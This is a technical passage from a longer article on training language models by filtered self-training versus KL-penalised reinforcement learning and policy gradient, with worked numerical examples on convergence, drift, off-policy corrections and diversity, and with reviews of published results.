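KL-penalised reinforcement learning aims instead for the Boltzmann target, which weights the reference model's outputs by exp(r/β). With a binary reward and β = 1, the correct outputs get a weight of e and the wrong one a weight of 1. A, B and C then have probabilities 0.48, 0.16 and 0.36. (RAFT with K = 2 gave the same rounded figures, but only by coincidence.)

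Korbak and colleagues interpret this target as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. They also show that the training objective J_β is an evidence lower bound. We can see how this differs from EM by writing the bound from earlier with log p(O = 1 | x, y) = r/β, leaving out a constant:

F(q, θ) = E_q[ r/β ] − KL( q ‖ p_θ(· | x) ).

In KL-penalised reinforcement learning, the model being trained corresponds to q and the fixed reference model to p_θ, so the whole training run is an approximate E-step. Filtered self-training adds an M-step, which makes the posterior the prior for the next round.

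In Bayesian terms, each round counts the same evidence again. This has no effect when the evidence is that an output passed a filter, because conditioning twice on the same event is the same as conditioning once. But when the evidence only makes some outputs more plausible than others, counting it twice doubles its influence.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the fixed prior prevents collapse. Without it, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and exploration were perfect. With a graded reward, repeated rounds approach the same collapsed policy, although each round has its own posterior.

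They also recommend deciding which posterior to aim for separately from how to approximate it. The loop does not keep these decisions separate when rewards are graded, because running it for longer changes the target instead of bringing the model closer to it.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving the model unchanged and sampling from the fixed-prior posterior, which it does without access to the model's weights. It runs several attempts at a task in parallel and, at certain steps, drops unpromising attempts and copies promising ones, guided by a small separate model that predicts future reward. On three tasks (online shopping, science experiments and crafting in a Minecraft-style game), this beat prompting, and with enough computation at test time it also beat GRPO. Running more attempts in parallel brings the samples closer to the same posterior.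 However, the paper also allows keeping only the best attempt at the end, which is no longer a sample from that posterior.

### Moving the reference lowers the temperature

Suppose a trainer solves the KL-penalised problem exactly, makes the result the new reference model, and solves it again. Each round then finds

p_{t+1} = the policy p that maximises E_p[r] − β · KL( p ‖ p_t ),

and the solution is p_t · exp(r/β), rescaled. This procedure is called policy mirror descent. It resembles gradient ascent with a limited step size, except that KL divergence from the current policy measures the length of the step.

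*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* uses this identity to describe its refreshed rounds, in which the latest model generates the next dataset. The exponents add, so K exact rounds at β give the Boltzmann target of the original model at β/K. For example, two rounds at β = 1 give the same result as one round at β = 0.5. The loop therefore passes through a series of posteriors at ever lower temperatures instead of settling on the one that Korbak and colleagues describe.

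The table gives the probabilities of A, B and C under three versions of the loop, all starting from 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60.

| Exact rounds | Filter, binary reward | f(r) = r, rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 | exp(r), binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.857, 0.143, 0 | 0.48, 0.16, 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.923, 0.077, 0 | 0.62, 0.21, 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.990, 0.010, 0 | 0.74, 0.25, 0.01 |
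| Limit | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |

All three are mirror descent. Since f = exp(log f) for any positive f, an EM round is a mirror-descent step with log f(r) as the reward and β = 1. A filter gives failures a reward of minus infinity, so it needs only one step.

Each round improves a different penalised objective because the reference changes between rounds. *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* (2026) makes this point about a similar procedure for controlling a linear system whose dynamics are not fully known. It also proves that if the dynamics are known and the penalty weight is constant, no round increases a certain fixed cost. In self-training with exponential weights, the corresponding fixed quantity is the EM likelihood, log E[exp(r/β)], which never decreases.

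A trainer who wants the original Boltzmann target can still sample from the latest model, but the weights must then correct for the change of sampler. According to the target-matching theorem in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, the weight has to be proportional to

[ p_ref(y | x) / p_t(y | x) ] · exp(r(x, y)/β).

After one exact round at β = 1, A's weight is (0.30/0.483) · e = 1.69 and C's is 0.60/0.356 = 1.69. B's weight is also 1.69, so a second round does not change the model.

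Like other importance weights, this ratio is very noisy for long outputs. Raising it to a power c between 0 and 1 reduces the noise, and exact rounds then converge to p_ref · exp(r/(cβ)). With c = 0.5 and β = 2, the limit is again the target for β = 1. The pass rate in the example rises from 0.40 to 0.52, then 0.59, and approaches 0.64. Setting c = 0 removes the correction, so the temperature keeps falling.

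### Selection by preference

Selection can also happen without anyone planning a training loop. Many image generators offer several versions of a picture, users pick the one they like, and the chosen pictures end up in datasets for later models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this process. In the paper's model, a user sees K samples from the current generator and picks sample i with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ), and the next generator fits the chosen samples exactly.

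As K grows, the selection approaches exact exponential weighting with β = 1, so t rounds match KL-penalised reinforcement learning with β = 1/t. A small K makes selection weaker, because no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of K in one round. With K = 2 and a binary reward, one round changes the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.38, 0.13 and 0.49, whereas an unlimited K would reduce C's to 0.36.

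Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises in each round by at least

[ (K − 1)/K ] · Var[exp(r)] / exp(r_max),

where r_max is the highest reward that the starting model can reach. In the example with K = 2, the average must rise from 1.69 to at least 1.82, and it actually reaches 1.88. The variance then tends to zero over repeated rounds.

The distribution therefore stays unchanged only when every output the model produces has the same reward. Many distributions satisfy this, including one that produces only B. But if p_0 gives some probability to the highest reward level, exact selection by reward converges to p_0 restricted to that level and rescaled, so lower-reward outputs disappear and those tied for the highest reward keep their relative proportions. With a binary reward, the limit is 0.75, 0.25 and 0, the same as for a filter.

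The limit changes if each round also includes data from a fixed source p_ref, such as real images or samples from the original model. Write λ for the ratio of curated to fixed data. When the process starts from p_ref, Ferbach and colleagues show that the average of exp(r) stays above its starting value by at least a fixed margin, which is positive unless all rewards are equal. If λ < 1/(K − 1), the divergence from the source also stays bounded:

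KL( p_t ‖ p_ref ) ≤ −log[ 1 − λ(K − 1) ].

The condition means that curated samples must make up less than 1/K of the data, or less than a quarter when users choose from four pictures. With K = 2 and one-third curated data, the bound is 0.69 however many rounds follow. The guaranteed gain is small, though. In the three-output example, the average of exp(r) stays above 1.71, compared with 1.69 at the start.

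Ferbach and colleagues tested these predictions on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500 by simulated choice. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator came to produce almost only aeroplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, the class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. When curated images made up one-third of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly even while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

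These experiments used an image generator and a graded reward, so they are weak evidence of how quickly a language model with a pass-or-fail check would lose variety. For such a model, mixing in the starting model's raw outputs puts failing outputs back into the training data. If raw and filtered outputs each make up half the data, exact rounds converge to probabilities of 0.525 for A, 0.175 for B and 0.30 for C, which fails the check. Mixing in only the starting model's passing outputs protects B without bringing C back.

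### Drift that the reward does not cause

If outputs A and B both earn a binary reward of 1, and A starts out three times as probable as B, exact EM keeps that ratio in every iteration. In a real loop, the ratio can change.

Sampling temperature is one cause. If each output is a single token, a temperature of 0.7 raises the A:B ratio from 3 to 4.8 in the first round. If the refit model reproduces this ratio at temperature 1, sampling at 0.7 raises it again to 9.4 in the second round and about 25 in the third. B's share of the correct outputs falls from 25% to 4% over the three rounds. For longer outputs the effect varies in size, because temperature acts on each token separately. Restarting from the base model doesn't prevent the drift if the refit is exact, because the samples still come from the latest model.

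A trainer can prevent it by sampling at temperature 1, or by applying the same temperature when computing the fine-tuning loss. In the second case, the sharpened distribution counts as the model, so the loop is EM on the pass rate at that temperature.

A temperature above 1 could preserve variety instead, as it does in *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR*. The controller there needs some random variation in its actions to learn how the system responds. This variation dies out if each policy is used unchanged as the next reference, but flattening the policy first prevents that. In a language model, repeated flattening would also erase the starting model's knowledge. If each round raises the probabilities to a power α below 1 before applying the reward, p_0 enters p_t with an exponent of only α^t, which for α = 0.9 is 0.35 after ten rounds.

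The limit then depends only on the reward. *FERPO* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a method that combines a KL penalty with a bonus for randomness. When the estimate of future reward is fixed and every fit is exact, the policy converges to a distribution that the estimate determines, and its KL distance from that limit shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. Such a limit may suit a robot with a limited set of movements, but for a language model with a binary filter it would make every passing string equally likely, however clumsy.

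Small batches also cause drift. Suppose the filter keeps n outputs for a prompt, and the refit reproduces their proportions exactly. B's expected share is still 25%, but its actual share varies by chance, and the next round starts from that actual share. With n = 10, B is missing from the batch 5.6% of the time, and a correct output with a 1% share is missing 90% of the time. An exact refit gives a missing output zero probability, so no later round can bring it back.

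Population geneticists call this process genetic drift. On average, each round multiplies the chance that two outputs drawn from the model differ by 1 − 1/n. In the example, this chance starts at 0.375, and after ten rounds it averages 0.13 with n = 10 and 0.34 with n = 100. A neural network never reproduces its batch exactly, so a solution missing from the batch can survive at a low probability or return through training on similar prompts. Keeping passing outputs from earlier rounds in the training data also slows the loss of solutions.

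EM's guarantee does not prevent either kind of drift, because the pass rate is 1 whether the model produces both A and B or only A.

### Why loops with binary rewards keep improving

Although one exact round is enough, ReST-EM's accuracy on its training problems kept rising from round to round. Partial refits explain some of this rise, but missing samples would produce gains over several rounds even if every refit were perfect.

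Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, 600 with a pass rate of 0.40 and 400 with a pass rate of 0.01, and the trainer draws 32 outputs for each. Nearly all the easier prompts have a passing output, but only about 110 of the harder ones do. If the refit model solves every prompt that had a passing output, it now solves about 710 prompts.

At the old pass rate, another 32 samples for each of the remaining 290 prompts would solve about 80 more, bringing the total to 790. A single round with 64 samples per prompt would reach the same total. If training on the other prompts has transferred to these 290 and raised their pass rate to 0.03, the second round would solve about 180 of them, for a total of 890, so only the extra 100 come from using the improved model.

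This is consistent with the small differences Singh and colleagues found between one large round and several ordinary ones. Larger batches can produce part of the effect of repetition, but not transfer.

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* gives a theoretical argument for refreshing the sampler. For a fixed total number of samples, exact exponential rounds are more likely to find a high-reward output than sampling only from the original model. At a starting pass rate of 0.01 and β = 1, two rounds of 32 samples find a correct output 69% of the time, compared with 47% for 64 samples from the original model.

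But the theorem assumes that the first round raises the prompt's pass rate even when its batch contains no correct output. In that case, a real trainer would have 32 equally weighted failures, which on average teach the model nothing new about that prompt. The advantage has to come from training on other prompts, so the theorem explains real gains only to the extent that training transfers between prompts. The paper's experiments can't show how much it transfers, because the logs didn't record how many prompts had useful samples.

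### Choosing when to stop

With exponential weights, a trainer can choose the number of rounds in advance by dividing β by the target effective temperature. With β = 1, a target of 0.25 takes four rounds. If the result isn't a whole number, the nearest one is usually close enough. For a target of 0.3, three rounds give 0.33.

Four rounds at β = 1 also use their samples better than one round at β = 0.25. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would give an equally precise estimate. At a pass rate of 0.01, 32 samples weighted for β = 0.25 have an effective size of about 2.5. Each of the four rounds at β = 1, also with 32 samples, has an effective size of at least 25. If the single round used all 128 samples from the four rounds, its effective size would still be about 10.

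With graded rewards and f(r) = r, the gain in average reward from the next exact round equals the variance of the reward divided by its mean, so it can be estimated from the current batch. In the graded example, the average rises from 0.35 to 0.93 in the first round and to 0.96 in the second, after which the formula gives a further gain of only 0.02. If the reward has errors of about that size, another round is as likely to amplify the errors as to improve the outputs.

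With a binary filter, the loop is still finding new solutions as long as the share of training prompts with at least one passing output is rising. Once that share and the pass rate on validation prompts both level off, further rounds mostly add drift.

The KL divergence from the starting model can detect that drift. For a prompt with starting pass rate p and a model that now almost always passes,

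KL( p_t ‖ p_0 ) ≈ log(1/p) + KL( p_t(· | pass) ‖ p_0(· | pass) ).

The first term is the divergence due to passing, and the second measures how far the proportions among correct outputs have moved. In the three-output example, exact EM gives a total of 0.92 and stays there. Two rounds at temperature 0.7 give 0.99, and a complete collapse onto A gives 1.20. To estimate the divergence on the left-hand side, a trainer samples from the current model at temperature 1 and averages log p_t − log p_0, using prompts whose starting pass rate is high enough to measure. If the divergence keeps rising after the pass rate has levelled off, the model from an earlier round is probably better.

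## Choosing between filtering and policy gradient: how the updates differ

Filtered self-training and policy gradient can start from the same samples and rewards. Their expected gradients are the same as long as the model being trained matches the one that generated the samples, and begin to differ as training changes the model.

### Successes and failures carry the same expected gradient

Let s be the sampler and r a binary reward. For one prompt, the two expected gradients are

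filtering: Σ_y s(y | x) · r(x, y) · ∇ log p_θ(y | x)

policy gradient: Σ_y p_θ(y | x) · r(x, y) · ∇ log p_θ(y | x).

The second line is the gradient of the pass rate, because ∇p_θ equals p_θ · ∇ log p_θ. The lines are identical for any architecture when s is the current model.

Suppose the three-output model stores one score for each output and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials. Raising the log-probability of one output increases its score by one minus its probability and decreases every other score by that other output's probability. For a failure with a negative weight, the signs reverse.

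| Sampled output | Weight | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +0.70 | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| B | +1 | −0.30 | +0.90 | −0.60 |
| C | −1 | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.40 |

Filtering uses only the first two rows. The model samples A with probability 0.30 and B with probability 0.10, so the average push is +0.18 on A, +0.06 on B and −0.24 on C. Filtering therefore lowers the probability of the wrong output, C, even though C never appears in the training data, because the probabilities have to sum to one.

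Using only failures would give 0.60 times the last row, which is again +0.18, +0.06 and −0.24, because raising the chance of success is the same as lowering the chance of failure. With a baseline equal to the pass rate p, successes supply a share 1 − p of the expected gradient and failures supply the remaining p. At a pass rate of 0.04, 96% of the gradient comes from successes, and at a pass rate of 0.90, 90% comes from failures.

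The estimates do differ in noise. The table gives the variance of the push from a single sampled output, summed over all the scores. The second prompt has one correct output, which has probability 0.04, and a very large number of different wrong ones.

| Samples used | Three-output prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Failures only | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| All, with the pass rate as baseline | 0.07 | 0.03 |

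On the first prompt, filtering needs about four times as many samples as policy gradient with a baseline to reach the same precision. On the hard prompt, it needs almost no extra samples, and failed samples add mostly noise to the policy gradient update if there is no baseline.

### After the first step

A complete refit to the posterior keeps the ratio of A to B at 3 to 1. A single gradient step of size one adds 0.18 to A's score and 0.06 to B's, so the ratio rises to 3 · e^0.12, or about 3.4 to 1. The rise is the same for both methods because they share the gradient.

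If the trainer keeps taking unit steps on the same filtered samples, the ratio of A's probability to B's climbs to about 4.4 to 1, then returns to 3 to 1 as the model approaches the posterior. Under policy gradient with fresh samples, the ratio doesn't return. In the limit of small steps, it reaches about 11 to 1 by the time the pass rate is 95%, and it continues to grow. More probable outputs receive larger updates, and expected reward is the same for a model that alternates between A and B as for one that always gives A.

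A natural-gradient step avoids this by rescaling the gradient according to how much each change in the scores would alter the distribution, measured by KL divergence. Here it adds the same amount to the scores of A and B, so their probabilities stay at a ratio of 3 to 1. With a step size of 1/β, it is the mirror-descent step from the previous section.

A KL penalty also fixes the ratio, but only at the optimum. Its gradient is zero when the model equals the reference model and grows as the model moves away, so the penalty doesn't change the first update. An early-stopped refit and a well-regularised policy-gradient run can therefore be closer to each other than either is to the plain version of its own method.

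### What goes wrong with old samples

Generating outputs is expensive, so trainers reuse them. Suppose the samples came from the original model, with probabilities 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, but training has since moved the model to 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20. The methods now push in quite different directions:

| Update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering on the old samples | +0.02 | +0.06 | −0.08 |
| Policy gradient on fresh samples | +0.14 | +0.02 | −0.16 |
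| Old samples with a baseline of 0.40, uncorrected | +0.18 | +0.06 | −0.24 |

Filtering favours B, because the model now produces B too rarely relative to the old posterior. Policy gradient on fresh samples favours A, which the model already produces more often. The values in the last row are the same as at the start, and would be the same for any current model. This is because the weights 0.6, 0.6 and −0.4 average to zero over the old samples, so the current probabilities cancel. C's score therefore falls by the same amount at every step, long after the model has stopped producing C.

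Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, trace this to the objective that the uncorrected update increases. In the example it is

0.18 · log p_θ(A) + 0.06 · log p_θ(B) − 0.24 · log p_θ(C),

which has no maximum, since the last term grows without limit as C's probability approaches zero. Reducing that probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² doubles the objective, from about 3.2 to 6.5, and improves the pass rate by less than one in a million. In a neural network, such pushes go through shared parameters and eventually damage everything else the model does. On fresh samples the problem doesn't arise, because an output that the model almost never produces almost never turns up in the batch.

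On fresh samples, the baseline only reduces noise, but Le Roux and colleagues prove that on old samples a positive baseline pushes the model away from the old sampler and a negative one pulls it closer. With rewards of +1 and −1, a baseline of −1 gives failures a weight of zero, which turns the method into filtering.

Weighting each sample by p_θ/s would restore the correct expected gradient, but the estimate would be noisy for long outputs. PPO and GRPO clip this ratio instead. With a clipping range of 0.2, a successful sample stops contributing once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a failed one stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. Applied to whole outputs, this rule would stop changing A's probability at 0.36 and C's at 0.48, although language-model trainers apply it to each token. Clipping makes a few updates per batch safe, but the trainer has to generate new samples before the model can move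 far from the sampler.

### Filtering as a lower bound on expected reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two methods away from the sampling model through an inequality that reinforcement-learning researchers had used before: u ≥ 1 + log u for every positive u, with equality only at u = 1. Let u = p_θ(y | x)/s(y | x). If rewards are never negative, the expected reward satisfies

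J(θ) = Σ_y s · r · u ≥ Σ_y s · r · (1 + log u) = Σ_y s · r · log p_θ + constant.

The sum on the right is the filtered fine-tuning objective, so increasing it raises a lower bound on expected reward. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a similar proof. Negative rewards reverse the inequality, as Le Roux and colleagues point out, so the argument applies to filtering but not to training on failures.

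The bound equals J at the sampling model, where every u is 1, and loosens as the model moves away from it. For the three-output prompt, both start at 0.40. After a complete refit, J is 1 but the bound is only 0.77. If the pass rate had started at 0.04, the bound would be 0.17 after a complete refit.

For a single prompt, EM gives a tighter lower bound on the new pass rate than the inequality above. If p₀ is the old pass rate and g is the average gain in log-probability on the kept outputs, the inequality guarantees a new pass rate of at least p₀ · (1 + g), and EM guarantees at least p₀ · e^g, which is never smaller. After the complete refit, g is log 2.5 and EM's bound is exactly 1. Both bounds have the same maximiser, so the looseness that Qin and Springenberg describe doesn't make fine-tuning on one prompt any worse at raising its pass rate.

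With many prompts, this looseness means that the filtered loss keeps weighting each prompt by its old pass rate, even if that rate has since risen from 0.04 to 0.60.

Their repair introduces a further distribution q and applies the inequality to p_θ/q:

J(θ) ≥ Σ_y s · (q/s) · r · log p_θ + constant.

This bound touches J where p_θ equals q. Importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning sets q to a slightly delayed copy of the model and trains on the filtered samples with weights q/s. If q were exactly the current model, the gradient would be the policy gradient. For the model with probabilities 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, A gets a weight of 2.33 and B a weight of 1, so the new target ratio of A to B is 7 to 1. The weighting follows expected reward more closely by changing the proportions that EM preserves.

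To control the noise, Qin and Springenberg either clip the weights or smooth their logarithms. For language models, the clipping limits are 0.2 and 1.8 per token. The bound remains valid after clipping because the inequality holds for any positive q, but the optimum may change.

They report 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 64.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both scores are better than those from ordinary fine-tuning on the same curated data. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 66.7% means 20 correct answers, and each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) used the method as a baseline with the same limits. It trained much like the paper's proposed method but ended up somewhat worse.

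*GFT* (2026) derives fine-tuning on human or expert demonstrations as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly and an importance weight of 1/p_θ. A demonstration with probability 0.10 under the model gets a weight of 10, and one with a probability of one in a million gets a weight of a million. The paper concludes that such training has very sparse rewards and high variance. That criticism doesn't apply to fresh self-generated samples, because they come from the model being trained and so have a weight of 1.

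### Using failures without letting them dominate

Filtering keeps the objective from growing without limit by dropping its unbounded part. The remaining part, 0.30 · log p_θ(A) + 0.10 · log p_θ(B), has a maximum of about −0.22, reached at the posterior. A trainer can therefore run many epochs on old successes without driving any score to minus infinity. According to Le Roux and colleagues, the drawbacks are that hard problems yield few usable samples and that the model stays closer to its sampler than necessary.

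An alternative, TOPR, gives successes a weight of 1, as in filtering. It gives each failure the weight p_θ/s, capped at 1, so its influence shrinks as the model becomes less likely to produce it. The resulting objective has an upper limit, which any positive minimum weight on failures would provably remove.

For the model at 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, C's weight is 0.20/0.60, or one-third. The failures then contribute +0.14, +0.02 and −0.16, which equals the full policy gradient on fresh samples. This happens whenever every failure has become less likely than it was at sampling, because the cut-off then leaves their weights unchanged. TOPR adds the filtering update from the old successes, for a total of +0.16, +0.08 and −0.24. It keeps some of the pull back towards B and also recovers up-to-date information from the failures, which filtering discards.

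Keeping the weight of successes at 1 also lets the model keep learning from successes it has become unlikely to repeat. With an ordinary importance weight, these successes hardly affect training, so the model may never learn to produce them again.

Le Roux and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with rewards of +1 and −1 and no KL penalty. They drew 16 solutions for each GSM8K problem and 32 for each MATH problem, then trained for one epoch on the whole set. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, until most of its outputs no longer contained a readable answer. PPO stopped improving. Training on successes alone was stable but ended substantially below TOPR, which nearly doubled the base model's accuracy on MATH.

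Accuracy also depended on the balance between successes and failures. It peaked when successes carried 10–20% of the total weight, whether they made up 10% or 50% of the data. With equal numbers of each, a baseline of 0.8 gives successes a 10% share, because each success has weight 0.2 and each failure −1.8. That is far above the baseline one would choose to reduce noise, which is the average reward, zero in this case.

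The case for the cut-off itself is less clear. In the default setting, plain importance weighting performed as well as TOPR, helped by a separate limit on gradient size and a dataset in which only a third of the outputs had failed. With 60% failures and a much looser gradient limit, plain weighting harmed the model, while TOPR still improved it. The cut-off therefore seems to help mainly with harder data and less careful settings.

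### Head-to-head accuracy

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison. It trains two models on NuminaMath (about 860,000 problems), sampling four responses to each of 1,024 prompts per iteration. Its version of RAFT discards wrong answers, and RAFT++ adds importance weights and PPO's clipping. The table shows average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks, with settings tuned separately for each method.

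| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| REINFORCE without uniform prompts | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Training on successes alone produced most of the available gain. RAFT++, which trains this way, finished within 0.2 points of GRPO on the Qwen model, too small a difference to rank them, and 0.8 points behind on Llama. It learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed at around iteration 100 and fell behind. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to its outputs becoming less varied. A second cause may be that RAFT++ discards failures, which supply more of the information as pass rates rise (see the arithmetic above).

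These runs collected new samples after only a few updates, so the gradient identity nearly held throughout and similar results are unsurprising. They are weaker evidence about loops like ReST-EM, which fit one large dataset for several epochs. Even in these runs, correcting for policy changes since sampling with clipped importance weights raised RAFT from 52.3 to 56.1 on Qwen, while unclipped weights did worse than no weights.

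REINFORCE here used rewards of +1 and −1 without a baseline. On a hard prompt, nearly every sample then lowers the probability of one of very many wrong outputs, which is the noisy case in the variance table. When Xiong and colleagues removed prompts with four incorrect responses, training reward on Llama rose considerably. Removing prompts with four correct responses helped little by itself. The last row of the table excludes both kinds of prompt.

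They conclude that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE mainly because it ignores prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong, and that dividing by the standard deviation hardly matters. But subtracting each prompt's average reward also gives those prompts zero weight, and the variant that made only this change didn't improve reward, so ignoring them can't be the whole explanation.

### Training on failures alone

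In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the two signals by updating on only the correct responses or only the incorrect ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with eight responses per prompt.

Trained only on its failed attempts, Qwen3-4B reached 94.0% on the MATH test set with its built-in reasoning mode switched off. GRPO reached 93.9%, and the original model reached 94.5% with reasoning switched on. Training only on successful attempts did not improve Qwen3-4B. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it raised single-attempt accuracy but reduced the benefit of making many attempts.

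These results are consistent with the gradient identity, though they appear to contradict it. Zhu and colleagues write the two objectives as the pass rate and minus the failure rate, which differ by a constant, so the two runs would have been the same with exact gradients. The difference must come from finite batches, reuse of samples within a batch, or the optimiser.

Finite batches could explain much of it. When the model always solves a prompt, the expected gradient is zero, but each sampled success still raises its own score and lowers all the others, so training on successes adds noise that favours whatever the batch contains. Training on failures has no effect on such a prompt. Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the gradients of individual tokens. A success suppresses every alternative to the sampled token, while a failure shifts probability to the alternatives in proportion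 to their current probabilities.

That proportionality is a weakness when the model is poor at the task. Suppose the correct output has probability 0.01 and the model samples a wrong output that has probability 0.20. A negative weight pushes the correct output up by 0.01 and the other wrong outputs up by 0.79 in total. Sampling the correct output would push it up by 0.99.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports this reading. Where the models were strong, training on successes alone worked about as well as training on failures alone, and each recovered most of the gain from using both. On logical reasoning tasks where the models were weak, training on successes was consistently better.

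The effect of training on failures also depends on the kind of failure. In *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), simple ways of adding failures often performed worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. Results improved across three models and seven benchmarks when the failures came from a separate model trained to write coherent solutions with wrong conclusions.

### Demonstrations weighted by the pass rate

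If neither the model's successes nor its failures are informative enough, a trainer can use solutions from elsewhere. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes on expert demonstrations and uses the model's own samples only to set the weights. For each question, it samples two answers, estimates the pass rate p, and multiplies the loss on the demonstration by 1 − p. Policy gradient with the pass rate as baseline gives a success the same weight. Questions that the model already solves therefore have almost no effect.

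This shows what happens when the supply of correct solutions no longer depends on the model. It isn't filtered self-training or EM on the model's pass rate, because the model never trains on its own outputs. The training set contained 10,000 multiple-choice mathematics questions with solutions from a much larger Qwen model. GRPO used eight samples per question. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH test set.

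| Qwen3 base model | Before training | GRPO | Demonstrations, equal weight | Demonstrations, weight 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 22.0 | 36.2 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 56.4 | 59.4 | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 69.6 | 71.4 | 76.4 | 79.0 |

GRPO was clearly better for the smallest model, while training on demonstrations was clearly better for the largest. Lucky guesses may have limited GRPO's gains, because it rewards any reasoning that ends in the right option, whereas a demonstration always supplies worked reasoning.

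Wen, He and colleagues present the method as useful when the sampling budget is small. With only two samples per question on the smallest model, GRPO solved none of the 2024 or 2025 AIME problems in 16 attempts. Their method solved two of the 30 problems from 2024 (6.67%) and three of the 30 from 2025 (10%), but the untrained model had already solved two and one. On MATH-500, GRPO with two samples scored 29.0, higher than their method's 24.2. This is weak evidence for an advantage at small budgets, and the results on the 4-billion-parameter model support the method better.

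### Which conditions favour which method

When each sample takes a lot of time or compute, as when a coding agent has to run a long test suite, filtering has an advantage. It can train for many epochs on one dataset, whereas clipped policy gradient soon needs new samples. If most of the samples fail, however, filtering discards most of the data, and a tapered method such as TOPR makes better use of it.

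A low pass rate also favours filtering, although neither method learns from a group with no successes. A trainer who filters can reuse a rare success for many rounds, or add solutions from a hinted model or a teacher, and the loss remains stable. Policy gradient needs importance weights to use the same data, and these weights are least reliable for solutions that the model rarely produces. As the pass rate rises, methods that learn from failures gain the advantage.

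Graded rewards favour policy gradient if the aim is a high average reward. A threshold gives a near miss and a disastrous output the same weight of zero, whereas policy gradient can penalise the disastrous output more. Rewards that vary by chance have a similar effect. Qin and Springenberg use a problem with two actions, one that succeeds half the time and one that always succeeds. Each exact round of filtering only doubles the odds of the better action, as with graded rewards of 1 and 0.5. Policy gradient keeps moving towards the better action for as long as it trains.

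Filtering is the safer choice for a team that can't tune many settings. Wen, He and colleagues first ran GRPO at the learning rate that worked for fine-tuning, and its reward collapsed towards zero at every model size. A rate ten times lower was stable enough, although some runs still deteriorated late in training, so they used an earlier checkpoint for those runs.

The two methods can be combined. *BRiTE* (2025) keeps the two steps of EM but generates the reasoning with reinforcement learning instead of rejection sampling, which should help most where plain sampling rarely succeeds. Training can also alternate between the methods, as it did for Seed1.5-VL. Reinforcement learning raises the pass rate, so the next round of filtering yields more successes, including some for prompts that previously had none.

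## Checking the side effects: diversity, forgetting and reward exploitation

Filtering and policy gradient often reach similar accuracy, so the choice between them may depend on their side effects. Training can narrow the range of correct solutions the model produces, damage abilities outside the target task, or teach the model to exploit errors in the reward. The EM view's predictions about these effects assume exact sampling and complete refits. Many published comparisons do not meet these assumptions, because they update the model after every small batch or fine-tune it on another model's outputs.

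### Measuring diversity

In the three-output example, exact filtering keeps A three times as probable as B, whereas small policy-gradient steps increase that ratio.

The usual measure of diversity is entropy, −Σ p log p, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly. But entropy also falls when a model stops making mistakes, as the table shows for A, B and C.

| Model | Pass rate | Entropy, all outputs | Entropy, correct outputs only |
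|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Filtering, complete refit | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Filtering, partial refit with A and B still at 3 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Small policy-gradient steps | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

Only the quantity in the last column tests the EM prediction. A trainer can estimate it by averaging −log p_θ(y | x) over passing samples and adding the log of the pass rate. For long outputs, it also reflects differences in wording, so a drop may only mean that the model has converged on one phrasing.

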